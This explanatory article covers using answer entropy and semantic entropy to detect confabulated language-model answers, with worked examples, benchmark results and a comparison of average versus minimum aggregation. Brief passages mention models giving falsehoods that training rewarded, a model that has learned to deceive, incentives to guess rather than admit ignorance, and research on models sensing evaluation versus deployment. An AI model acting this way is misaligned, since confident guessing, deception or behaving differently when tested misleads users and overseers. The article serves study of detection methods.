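# Using answer entropy to filter unreliable outputs from language models: ranking by average versus minimum entropy

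## Why a made-up answer tends to change when the question is asked again

Answer entropy measures how much a language model's answers vary when it is asked the same question several times. It is zero when every answer is the same and grows as the answers vary more. It is mainly used as a filter, because false answers that a model makes up tend to change when the question is asked again. Varied answers are therefore a reason for suspicion, and a system that detects them can withhold the answer, pass it to a person for checking, or look the fact up instead.

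Someone checking a generated biography, a document or a model under study will usually ask several questions about it, and each question has its own entropy. Ranking these items by trustworthiness requires reducing each item's entropies to one number, such as the mean or the minimum. These two measures can rank the same items in different orders.

### How a model draws an answer

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Before each token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the software picks a token at random according to those probabilities. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process with the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities. If an answer has three tokens, and the most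 likely token at each step has a 60% probability, the answer made of those three tokens comes up only about 22% of the time.

A sample is one answer generated by drawing tokens at random. Ten samples come from ten separate runs on the same question, and no run has access to the others. Models that write out their reasoning before answering also draw the reasoning tokens at random, so two runs can diverge long before either reaches an answer.

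Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness goes into each draw. The software divides every score z by the temperature T before it applies the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a model is choosing among three birth years (each a single token, for simplicity), with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the same scores give 78, 20 and 2%. At temperature 2, they give roughly 47, 33 and 19%. At temperature 0, software always takes the most likely token, so every sample gives the first year, and asking again can't show whether that year is a fact or an invention.

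### Confabulation and its neighbours

When a language model is asked what year Shakespeare was born, it gives nearly all the probability to one answer because its training text repeats that year so often. For a minor poet whom the training text mentions only twice, the probabilities still have to add up to one, so they are spread over dozens of plausible years. A year sampled from that spread is fluent and specific but probably wrong, and a second sample will probably give a different year. The model can also answer "I don't know", but only if training has given that answer enough probability.

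*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) opens with an example of a made-up answer that changed each time. A state-of-the-art open-source model was asked for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, as a day and a month, and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all of them wrong. Someone who asked only once would have seen a date in the right format and no sign that it was wrong.

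Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use the word confabulation for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary. Arbitrary means that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number used to start the random draws. In their example, a model is asked about the target of the cancer drug Sotorasib. It sometimes gives the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes gives KRAS G12D, although the instructions are identical. The right answer can therefore be among the samples, but whether a user who asks only once gets it is a matter of luck.

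"Hallucination", the everyday word for false output from a model, covers more than made-up answers. Farquhar and colleagues consider the broad category unhelpful because the errors in it have different mechanisms. A model may repeat a misconception that was common in its training text, or make the same reasoning mistake whenever it meets a certain kind of problem. It may also produce a falsehood because training rewarded it, which is the closest a model comes to lying deliberately. In each case, a stable cause pushes the samples towards the same false answer, so asking again changes little. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that the method will not catch consistent mistakes.

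It is a good rule of thumb that confabulations vary and other errors do not, but it can fail in both directions. An arithmetic slip that turns up in three samples out of ten is wrong and arbitrary, so it counts as a confabulation under the definition, whatever its cause. A model that has learned to deceive could also invent a new story each time.

### Shannon entropy

The standard measure of scatter comes from information theory. For each distinct answer, let p be the share of samples that gave it. The Shannon entropy is

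H = −Σ p ln p

with the sum running over the distinct answers. Because the logarithm is the natural one, the unit is the nat. Three splits of ten samples show the scale:

- All ten agree. The only share is 1, ln 1 is 0, and H = 0.
- Eight give one answer and two give another. H = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50 nats.
- The ten split evenly over five answers. Each share is 0.2, and H = −5 × 0.2 ln 0.2 = ln 5 = 1.61 nats.

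An even split over k answers has entropy H = ln k, so exp(H) can be read as the effective number of answers. This is five for an even split over five answers and about 1.65 for a split of eight to two. A further step groups answers by meaning, so that "1847" and "in the year 1847" count as the same answer.

Entropies are comparable only between questions sampled the same number of times at the same temperature. With N samples the entropy cannot exceed ln N, so Kalai's three different birthdays reach the maximum for three samples, ln 3 = 1.10 nats, while ten samples can reach 2.30. Entropy also rises with temperature. The three birth years with probabilities of 60, 30 and 10% at temperature 1 have an entropy of 0.90 nats, which falls to 0.59 at temperature 0.5 and rises to 1.04 at temperature 2.

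Entropy can also be low by chance. The share of samples that give each answer is an estimate of the model's underlying probability of giving it, and ten samples make a rough estimate. A model that gives its most likely answer 80% of the time will produce ten identical samples in about one run out of nine (0.8 to the tenth power is 0.107). The measured entropy is then zero, even though the model gives other answers 20% of the time. Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples per question for their sentence-length answers.

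### Not knowing, and having several good answers

The entropy formula doesn't measure truth, and answers can vary for a harmless reason. The question "When was this minor poet born?" has one right answer, so if a model's samples give five different years, they vary because the model lacks the information. This is called epistemic uncertainty, and better training data or a reference book would remove it.

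Park and Cho's *Efficient semantic uncertainty quantification in language models via diversity-steered sampling* gives an example of the other kind of spread, aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from a question having several good answers. Asked to name a way to measure the Hubble constant, the rate at which the universe is expanding, a reliable model may describe the distance ladder, which uses Cepheid variable stars and Type Ia supernovae to work out how far away galaxies are. On another run it may describe the time delays between several images of one quasar whose light a massive galaxy has bent. Both answers are correct. A narrower question would reduce this spread, though more knowledge would not, and Park and Cho suggest asking for a way that uses quasars. A model that lacked the knowledge might instead propose tracking the colour shift of moonlight reflected off distant asteroids, which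 is their example of a hallucination.

Entropy counts variation among valid answers and variation among made-up ones alike. Five equally common answers have an entropy of 1.61 nats whether they are five valid methods or five birth years, of which at least four are wrong. An entropy filter is therefore most reliable for questions that have a single short answer.

"Aleatoric" and "epistemic" can have a different meaning in the technical literature. The formal split that Park and Cho use is based on many possible versions of the model's weights, all plausible given the training data. The aleatoric part is the entropy of a single version's answers. The epistemic part is the average divergence between that version's distribution of answers and the distributions of the others. By these definitions, the scattered birth years from one model count as aleatoric, although nobody would call the question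 ambiguous. The plain sense of the terms is more useful for filtering because it separates scatter that signals an error from scatter that does not.

Some methods can detect the difference with only one model. Park and Cho adapt an earlier method that asks the model a question, then asks it again with the first answer included in the prompt. The method assumes that if a source knew the truth, its first answer would not influence its second, so it treats any such influence as a sign of missing knowledge. It requires extra prompting, which plain answer entropy does not.

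### Scoring a filter

Researchers test a filter on questions whose right answers they already know. The table below is an invented example with ten questions and ten sampled answers to each. For each question, the answer being judged is the most common of the ten.

| Question | Split of the ten samples | Entropy (nats) | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.00 | right |
| 2 | 9, 1 | 0.33 | right |
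| 3 | 8, 2 | 0.50 | wrong |
| 4 | 7, 3 | 0.61 | right |
| 5 | 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 | right |
| 6 | 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 | right |
| 7 | 5, 3, 2 | 1.03 | wrong |
| 8 | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.28 | right |
| 9 | 3, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 1.56 | wrong |
| 10 | 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.70 | wrong |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a more suspect score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. Four wrong answers and six right ones make 24 pairs. The wrong answers to questions 9 and 10 have higher entropy than all six right answers, the wrong answer to question 7 has higher entropy than five of them, and the wrong answer to question 3 has higher entropy than only two. So 19 pairs are in the correct order, and the AUROC is 19/24, or about 0.79. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

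AUROC measures the quality of the whole ranking without a cut-off, but a working filter needs one. Coverage and precision measure how the filter performs at a given cut-off. Coverage is the fraction of answers that the filter lets through, and precision is the fraction of those answers that are right. Some papers instead report the fraction of flagged answers that are wrong. With no filter, coverage is 1 and precision is 0.60. A filter that passes every answer with entropy below 1.00 nats lets six answers through, five of them right, so coverage is 0.60 and precision is 0.83.

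A stricter cut-off does not always raise precision. At 0.55 nats only three answers pass, and precision drops to 0.67 because one of them is the confident error on question 3. At 0.40 nats precision reaches 1, but the filter withholds eight of the ten answers, including four correct ones. A single wrong answer with low entropy lowers precision most when the filter is strict enough that few other answers pass.

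Farquhar and colleagues also summarize this trade-off with the area under the rejection accuracy curve (AURAC). Rejection accuracy is the same as precision in the paragraphs above, the accuracy on the questions that remain after the system refuses the most suspect ones. Its average over all ten possible cut-offs in the table is about 0.78, whereas refusing questions at random would give 0.60 on average.

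Unlike AUROC, precision also depends on how often the model is wrong before filtering. If each wrong answer in the table appeared twice, AUROC would stay at 0.79, because both the total number of pairs and the number of correctly ordered pairs would double. But a filter with its cut-off at 0.70 nats would now pass four right answers and two wrong ones instead of four and one, so its precision would fall from 0.80 to 0.67. A filter with the same AUROC on two models can therefore be useful on one and disappointing on the other.

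### How often current models guess

Under ordinary grading, a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Artificial Analysis (2025), an independent firm that tests AI models, argued that grading without a penalty for wrong answers gives models, and the laboratories that train them, an incentive to attempt every question.

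Artificial Analysis built a test called AA-Omniscience to measure the habit. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 open-ended questions, which models answer without tools. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that are not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer in half the cases where it failed to give the right one, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

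The rates differ widely between leading models. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the new GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, also at maximum effort. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2, so a general lack of knowledge does not explain its rate. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy was ten percentage points higher than Argon's, but it also guessed more often when it failed.

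The test asks each question only once, so its rates of false answers include both confabulations, which might change if the question were asked again, and learned falsehoods, which the model would repeat. The rates are therefore an upper limit on the share of false answers that answer entropy could catch.

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5% of the total. Leaving partial answers aside, its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was about 93%. Claude Opus 5.5 had a net score of 48, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, and gave wrong answers to 50% of the questions it didn't get right. That implies about 65% right and 17% wrong, or a precision of 79% before any filtering. Opus 5.5 answered more questions correctly than Carbon, but it also gave between three and four times as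 many wrong answers for a filter to catch.

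## Measuring entropy over meanings

Comparing answers character by character treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, which inflates entropy. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) give an example in *Semantic Uncertainty*. Suppose one model, asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" 50% of the time, "Rome" 40% and "London" 10%, while a second model answers "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% and "London" 10%. Both have an entropy of 0.94 nats over exact wordings, although the second names the right city 90% of the time. If the two wordings of Paris count as one answer, the second model's entropy falls to 0.33 nats, while the first model's stays at 0.94.

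Longer answers make the problem worse. A one-word answer leaves little room for rephrasing, but a sentence can state the same fact in dozens of ways, so ten samples may be ten different strings with the same meaning. Length also distorts any entropy computed from token probabilities. Each extra token lowers the probability of the whole answer, so long answers add more to the entropy. A common correction, length normalization, replaces the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities with their average, but it still treats paraphrases as different answers. Farquhar and colleagues note that length normalization has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

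Kuhn and colleagues' solution was semantic entropy, which is answer entropy computed after answers with the same meaning have gone into one group.

### From ten answers to one number

Two answers have the same meaning, and belong in the same group, if each entails the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The test has to include the question because a short answer like "Paris" is not a statement on its own. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", it entails "The capital of France is Paris."

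A second language model makes these judgements. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues used the general-purpose model GPT-3.5 with a short prompt, because its judgements agreed well with human raters'.

In the invented example below, someone asks a model ten times which city a minor poet died in. The third column gives the probability of each exact wording.

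| Sample | Answer | Probability | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lisbon | 0.20 | A |
| 2 | In Lisbon | 0.10 | A |
| 3 | Porto | 0.09 | B |
| 4 | It was Lisbon | 0.06 | A |
| 5 | She died in Lisbon | 0.05 | A |
| 6 | In Porto | 0.04 | B |
| 7 | The poet died in Lisbon | 0.02 | A |
| 8 | Coimbra | 0.04 | C |
| 9 | She died in the city of Lisbon | 0.01 | A |
| 10 | It was Porto | 0.03 | B |

The software takes the answers in order. Sample 1 starts group A. Samples 1 and 2 entail each other, so sample 2 joins group A. Sample 3 fails this test and starts group B. The software needs to compare each later answer only with the first member of each existing group, because two answers that mean the same as a third should mean the same as each other. Sorting these ten answers takes 12 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 45.

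The discrete version of semantic entropy then counts the answers in each group. The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which give an entropy of 0.90 nats. Entropy over exact wordings would be 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples, because no two answers have the same wording.

The standard version adds up probabilities instead of counting. For a group c, with p(s) the probability of wording s,

P(c) = Σ_{s in c} p(s) / Σ_{all s} p(s)

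H = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

Here the groups add up to 0.44, 0.16 and 0.04, a total of 0.64. Dividing by that total gives 0.69, 0.25 and 0.06, and an entropy of 0.78 nats. The missing 0.36 belongs to wordings that did not turn up in the ten samples, and the division removes it from the calculation. (Farquhar and colleagues also apply length normalization to the probabilities before adding them, which the example leaves out.)

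The discrete version requires only the text of the answers, so it works with commercial models whose providers do not reveal token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that this is because counting answers and adding their probabilities give each meaning nearly the same share on average. The probabilities help mainly when a very rare meaning happens to be sampled, because its low probability then reduces its weight.

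### How well it predicts wrong answers

Kuhn and colleagues first tested the method on OPT, a family of open models, with about 8,000 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA. They generated ten answers to each question. For the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, the ten answers contained an average of 3.89 different meanings when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, and counting the meanings reached 0.79. On CoQA, where the model reads a passage before it answers, semantic entropy reached 0.77 and counting reached 0.66. A temperature of 0.5 worked best, because lower settings gave too little variety and higher ones gave more wrong answers.

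Later work usually builds on the larger test by Farquhar and colleagues, although its models are now old. The six models were LLaMA 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. Each answered 400 test questions from each of five collections: trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), life sciences (BioASQ), real Google searches (NQ-Open) and elementary mathematics problems (SVAMP). The researchers withheld the passages that accompany some of these questions because models given the passages made too few mistakes to study.

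Entropy was calculated from ten one-sentence answers sampled at temperature 1. GPT-4 judged an additional answer, sampled at temperature 0.1, by comparing it with the reference answer. The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and question collection.

| Score | How it works | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Entropy over groups of answers with the same meaning | 0.790 |
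| P(True) | The model sees its sampled answers and gives the probability that the likeliest one is true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Entropy over exact wordings, with length normalization | 0.691 |
| Trained classifier | Logistic regression on the model's internal state, trained on questions with known answers | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. It needs no training data, whereas P(True) used up to 20 worked examples in the prompt. The classifier did worse when its training questions came from a different collection than the test questions. The test counted every kind of wrong answer, including false beliefs that a model repeats consistently, so Farquhar and colleagues regard 0.790 as a lower bound on the method's score for detecting confabulations alone.

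Semantic entropy also had the highest AURAC, the average accuracy over all refusal cut-offs. Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, measured AURAC with five short answers per question. For the base version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, refusing SQuAD questions in order of semantic entropy gave an average accuracy of 33.8%. Using a trained classifier instead gave 21.2%. The classifier's AUROC was 0.52, close to guessing, so 21.2% should be roughly the model's accuracy without a filter. Filtering by semantic entropy raised accuracy by more than half, but on average about two thirds of the answers that passed were wrong. On TriviaQA, where the same model is far more accurate, the average was 79.4%.

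Semantic entropy's lead of about 0.1 over the other scores has not appeared in every comparison. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues found that P(True) beat it on TriviaQA for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.75. Farquhar and colleagues had already noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size. McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven scores on five newer models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. An entropy over exact wordings came third or fourth, while semantic entropy came between seventh and eleventh.

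These results leave little doubt that scattered answers predict errors, but the benefit of grouping them by meaning varies with the model and the questions. The tests used only open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so they do not show how large the benefit is for the leading models of 2026.

### Where grouping goes wrong

Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand to check the entailment model. It was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Even one error can change the entropy considerably. In the poet example, if the entailment model puts "She died in the city of Lisbon" in a group of its own, the split becomes 5, 3, 1, 1 and the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.17 nats. If it merges the Porto and Lisbon groups, the split becomes 9, 1 and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats.

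McCabe and colleagues measured how often answers with the same meaning are split into different groups. They drew 100 answers from GPT-4o-mini to each of 131 questions, and a person sorted the answers by meaning. On the questions where the person put all 100 answers in one group, a newer version of DeBERTa kept 89% of the pairs of answers together, and GPT-4o-mini, used as the judge, kept only 80%. GPT-4o-mini's error rate is equivalent to putting one answer out of ten in its own group, which separates 9 of the 45 pairs, or 20%. That would give a unanimous question an entropy of 0.33 nats instead of zero, so an entropy filter with a strict cut-off would needlessly withhold some of these answers.

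Other errors come from answers that differ in precision. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others only the year. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the two-way test put them in separate groups and the method flagged a correct answer as a confabulation. Entropy over exact wordings did not produce this false alarm.

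In a separate experiment on biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser test, grouping two answers if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This test would group "1998" with "1 October 1998", but it can also merge answers that conflict. If "1998" is the first member of a group, "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998" can both join it, because the software compares each of them only with the first member.

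Vague answers cause the same difficulty. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues asked for whose coronation William Walton wrote the march "Crown Imperial". The answer "queen elizabeth ii" entails "queen elizabeth", but "queen elizabeth" could also mean Elizabeth I. Because the entailment runs only one way, neither putting the answers in one group nor separating them describes their relation correctly.

Whether two answers mean the same thing can also depend on the question. In a summary of their work, Farquhar and colleagues report that the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which organ encephalitis inflames. The terms are close enough in many conversations, but only "brain" is right here. Grouping them together lowers the entropy and can let a wrong answer through. Farquhar and colleagues recommend checking real examples of the groups before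 using the method in a product.

Semantic entropy also ignores how close the groups are to each other in meaning. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues point out in *Kernel Language Entropy* that it separates "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as it separates "apple" from "house". Their alternative builds a table of similarities between all the answers and scales it so that its eigenvalues add up to one. The score is the Shannon entropy of those eigenvalues, which is lower when the answers are close in meaning. They prove that this score equals ordinary semantic entropy for a suitable table with similarity only inside the groups. The score was among the top three in the ranking by McCabe and colleagues, but it requires the entailment model to compare every pair of answers.

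### Why a few samples give too low an entropy

The simplest way to estimate entropy is to put the observed shares into the formula. This plug-in estimate is too low on average.

Entropy estimated from only two samples can be too low on average. Suppose a model gives each of two answers with equal probability, so the true entropy is ln 2 = 0.69 nats. Two samples agree half the time, which gives an estimate of zero, and differ half the time, which gives 0.69. The average estimate is 0.35, half the true value. No estimate can be too high here because the true split is already even, so the samples can only match it or look more lopsided.

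More samples reduce the error but don't eliminate it. With five equally likely meanings and ten samples, the plug-in estimate averages 1.38 nats, while the true entropy is 1.61. In 48% of runs, at least one meaning never appears, so it contributes nothing to the sum. Rare meanings are even easier to miss. If five meanings have probabilities proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, the rarest appears fewer than 0.9 times on average in ten samples.

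McCabe and colleagues measured the shortfall on real questions by treating the semantic entropy from 100 samples as the true value. With ten samples, the error was largest on BioASQ, whose questions can have up to 15 reference answers. The plug-in estimate's mean squared error there was between 1.64 and 2.04, depending on the model. Taking the square root gives a typical error of about 1.3 to 1.4 nats per question, and the highest entropy that ten samples can give is 2.30 nats.

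A filter can tolerate some underestimation. If the plug-in estimate were too low by the same amount for every question, the ranking would not change. But the shortfall is larger for questions whose answers have many different meanings, so the estimates for the most uncertain questions end up closer to those for moderately uncertain ones. The shortfall also grows as the number of samples falls, so a cut-off chosen with ten samples per question will let too many answers through if the system later draws only five.

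Adding up token probabilities does not solve the problem, because dividing by the total discards the probability of unseen answers. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues show this with two versions of the Walton question. The sampled answers are the same in both, but they account for 80% of the model's probability in one version and only 40% in the other, which leaves 60% on unseen answers. After the division, the shares are identical, so the semantic entropy is 1.07 nats in both versions.

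Their own score, evidential semantic entropy, keeps the missing probability. For the Walton question, it divides that probability equally among five possibilities: George VI, Elizabeth II, another Queen Elizabeth, Edward VIII and anyone else. It divides the probability of the vague answer "queen elizabeth" between the two Elizabeths. The score is the entropy of the resulting distribution, which is 1.27 nats for the first version and 1.52 for the second.

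The missing probability can also separate questions on which all the samples agree. Falcon 40B named Charles Dickens as the creator of Sergeant Cuff in every sample, although the right answer is Wilkie Collins. Asked about the reflectivity of heavenly bodies, it gave the right answer, albedo, in every sample. Semantic entropy was zero for both questions, but the evidential score was higher for the wrong answer (0.33 nats) than for the right one (0.20 nats) because more of the probability was missing.

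Across 40 combinations of model and question collection, with five samples per question, the evidential score beat semantic entropy significantly more often than not. The gains were modest. On TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.83 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.79 to 0.80 for Falcon 40B. The score requires token probabilities and short answers. A long answer has a low probability even when all the model's likely answers state the same fact, so almost all of the probability would appear to be missing.

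### Reaching the same accuracy with fewer samples

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest after seeing only some of them. If many species have turned up exactly once, there are probably others still unseen. McCabe and colleagues apply an estimate from that field, the Good–Turing estimate, to meanings:

estimated number of meanings = k × N / (N − f₁)

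where N is the number of samples, k is the number of different meanings among them and f₁ is the number of meanings that appeared exactly once. The poet example has three meanings, one of which appeared once, so the estimate is 3 × 10/9, or about 3.3. Ten samples that split 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 give 6 × 10/7, or about 8.6.

The formula divides by zero if every answer is different, so in that case McCabe and colleagues use a second estimate, based on how strongly the answers entail one another. Otherwise, they use the larger of the two estimates.

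The estimated number of meanings can also be used to correct the entropy. The correction shrinks the observed shares to leave some probability for unseen meanings, and gives more weight to rare meanings because a sample is likely to miss others like them. With the Good–Turing estimate, the entropy in the poet example rises from 0.90 to 1.06 nats. On BioASQ, the full correction reduced the mean squared error to between 0.69 and 0.83, less than half the plug-in figure for most models. It can overestimate the entropy when a very rare meaning happens to appear early, as it did on three questions for one model.

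The estimated number of meanings was more useful than the entropy for catching wrong answers. That number ranked between first and fourth among the eleven scores, while the corrected entropy ranked fourth or fifth. A system that only has to rank questions may not need the entropy formula.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, take a Bayesian approach. They begin with a wide range of possible distributions over meanings, and each new sample makes some of these more plausible and others less. The estimate is the average entropy over the whole range, weighted by plausibility. Let c_i be the number of times meaning i has appeared, a_i = α + c_i for a small constant α, and A the sum of all the a_i. Then

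expected entropy = ψ(A + 1) − Σ (a_i / A) ψ(a_i + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, a smooth function that grows roughly like the logarithm. Suppose that only two meanings are possible and that every split between them is equally plausible at the start, which corresponds to α = 1. After two identical answers, the plug-in estimate is zero, but the Bayesian estimate is 0.46 nats, because two samples could easily have missed the other meaning. After ten identical answers it is 0.25.

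Token probabilities narrow the range further. In the poet example, the six wordings of Lisbon have a combined probability of 0.44, so the probability of Lisbon must be at least 0.44. Even one sample can show that the entropy is low, because an answer with a probability of 0.97 leaves at most 0.03 for all other meanings. The number of possible meanings is unknown in practice, so Ciosek and colleagues use 200 training questions to estimate how common each number is.

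The Bayesian method also gives the variance of its estimate, a measure of uncertainty. The system can draw another answer only while this variance is above a chosen limit, so it uses fewer samples on easy questions and has more left for hard ones. Ciosek and colleagues needed on average 59% of the samples that earlier estimators needed to reach the same AUROC, equivalent to about six samples instead of ten.

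The Bayesian estimate helps most when there are few samples. Ciosek and colleagues tested it with three models on four question collections. With a fixed budget of two samples, its AUROC was 0.07 higher on average than that of discrete semantic entropy. With five samples, the difference was less than 0.02. Discrete semantic entropy can only be 0 or 0.69 with two samples, so it leaves most questions tied, and the Bayesian estimate uses token probabilities to break those ties.

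With only two samples, much simpler scores can also do better than the Bayesian estimate. For Mistral Small, the largest of the three models, P(True) scored 0.73 against the estimate's 0.71 on Google questions, and the probability of a single answer scored 0.70 against 0.67 on SQuAD.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection*, add two steps to the Bayesian method. First, they set the expected number of meanings for each question based on how improbable the most important tokens in a first answer were. Second, they search for new meanings by replacing a token that matters to the meaning with one of the three most likely alternatives and letting the model finish the answer from there. This produces unusual answers more often than ordinary sampling does, so they give each one less weight in the estimate.

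Sun and colleagues report that their method needs about half as many samples as existing methods when the budget is small. At equal budgets, it improved AUROC by 12.6% on average with two samples per question and by 6.3% with five. On TriviaQA with Llama 3.1 8B and two samples, ordinary semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.759. The Bayesian estimate with a fixed number of samples raised this to 0.798, and the full method, with adaptive sampling and the deliberate search, reached 0.855.

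Their way of labelling errors probably makes every method based on scatter look better than it would in ordinary use. They drew three answers to each question and marked the question as a hallucination if any of the three contradicted the reference. Scattered answers are more likely to include at least one wrong answer, even if the answer a user would see is right. Their AUROC figures are therefore not directly comparable with those of Farquhar and colleagues, who judged a single answer. The comparison between methods inside the study is fairer, because all the methods were scored against the same labels.

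### The cost, and probes that need only one pass

Farquhar and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as answering the question. They consider about five samples enough in practice, and the rest of the computation goes to comparing the answers. If ten answers are all different, they form 45 pairs, and testing each pair in both directions takes 90 calls to the entailment model. Kuhn and colleagues found that this takes little computation with a small model such as DeBERTa. Most questions need far fewer calls because their answers fall into a few groups.

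The computation needed for sampling is harder to avoid. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, it has to do so for every sample. Ranking items by several questions also multiplies the number of samples. An item with six questions and five samples per question needs 30 answers, so cutting the samples per question by 41% saves about 12 of them.

Semantic entropy probes avoid repeated sampling when the system is in use. A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's hidden states, the internal numbers the network computes as it processes text. To train the probe, researchers compute semantic entropy from repeated samples for a set of questions and label each question as high or low. The probe learns to predict that label from the hidden states, so scoring a new question then takes only one pass through the model.

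However, a probe requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial providers do not give, and it can learn any grouping errors in its training labels. Sun and colleagues describe single-pass methods of this kind as efficient but often less accurate than sampling several answers. The classifier that Farquhar and colleagues trained on hidden states also did worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions. It was trained to predict whether answers were right rather than to predict entropy, so an entropy probe may lose less accuracy, but anyone who uses one on a new subject should first compare its scores with sampled entropies there.

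## What the average and the minimum each reward

Let H_ij be the answer entropy of item i on question j, and let J be the number of questions. The average and the minimum are then

average_i = (H_i1 + H_i2 + … + H_iJ) / J

minimum_i = the lowest of H_i1, H_i2, …, H_iJ

Under either measure, items with lower values rank higher. The average depends on every question, while the minimum depends only on the question with the most consistent answers and wouldn't change even if all the other entropies doubled.

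### What can count as a question

In the most obvious case, J is the number of different questions about one subject, such as a poet's birth year, birthplace and first publisher. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) generated five questions for each claim in a long answer and found that averaging the five scores worked best overall.

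J can also be the number of rewordings of one question. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a test with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. The researchers asked the oracle whether the model under study believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then asked again with the two options reversed, because an oracle may be biased towards whichever option comes last.

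The context can change instead of the wording. *LODESTAR* (Hsu, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the same question with ten different passages from a search, one at a time, and keeps the answer with the lowest entropy. It computes entropy from the token probabilities of a single answer, so it needs no repeated samples. The language can change too, although *1+1>2* (2024) reports that choosing the best language for a question by entropy did about as well as random guessing. J could also be the number of different models answering the same question.

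Finally, J can be the number of steps in one piece of reasoning. Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, sampled five final answers after each step of a model's written solution. On 300 school mathematics problems, the solution was right 69% of the time if entropy never rose noticeably from one step to the next, and 47% if it did. The average and the minimum both ignore the order of the entropies, so neither shows whether entropy rose between steps.

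### Two items that change places

Suppose a model answers four questions about each of two items, with ten samples per question. For item A, all ten samples agree on one question, and on each of the other three they split evenly among five answers. For item B, the samples split eight to two on every question.

| Item | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
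| A | 0.00 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

By average entropy, B ranks first. By minimum entropy, A does.

Both orders are reasonable because they suit different uses. Assume that an answer is right as often as the model gives it, so that an answer with a consensus share of 80% is right 80% of the time. Real models meet this condition only roughly, and a falsehood learned in training breaks it. Someone who uses the most common answer to each of the four questions can expect 3.2 right answers about B, but only 1.6 about A (one from the unanimous question and 0.2 from each of the others). Someone who needs only one right answer should choose A, because its unanimous answer is more reliable than any answer about B.

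### The case for the average

The average suits a decision about the whole item. If a publisher will print a generated biography in full, and one wrong fact does about as much harm as another, the expected harm depends on how many facts are wrong across all the questions. Entropy is a rough stand-in for the chance that an answer is wrong, so adding up the entropies gives a rough estimate of that number.

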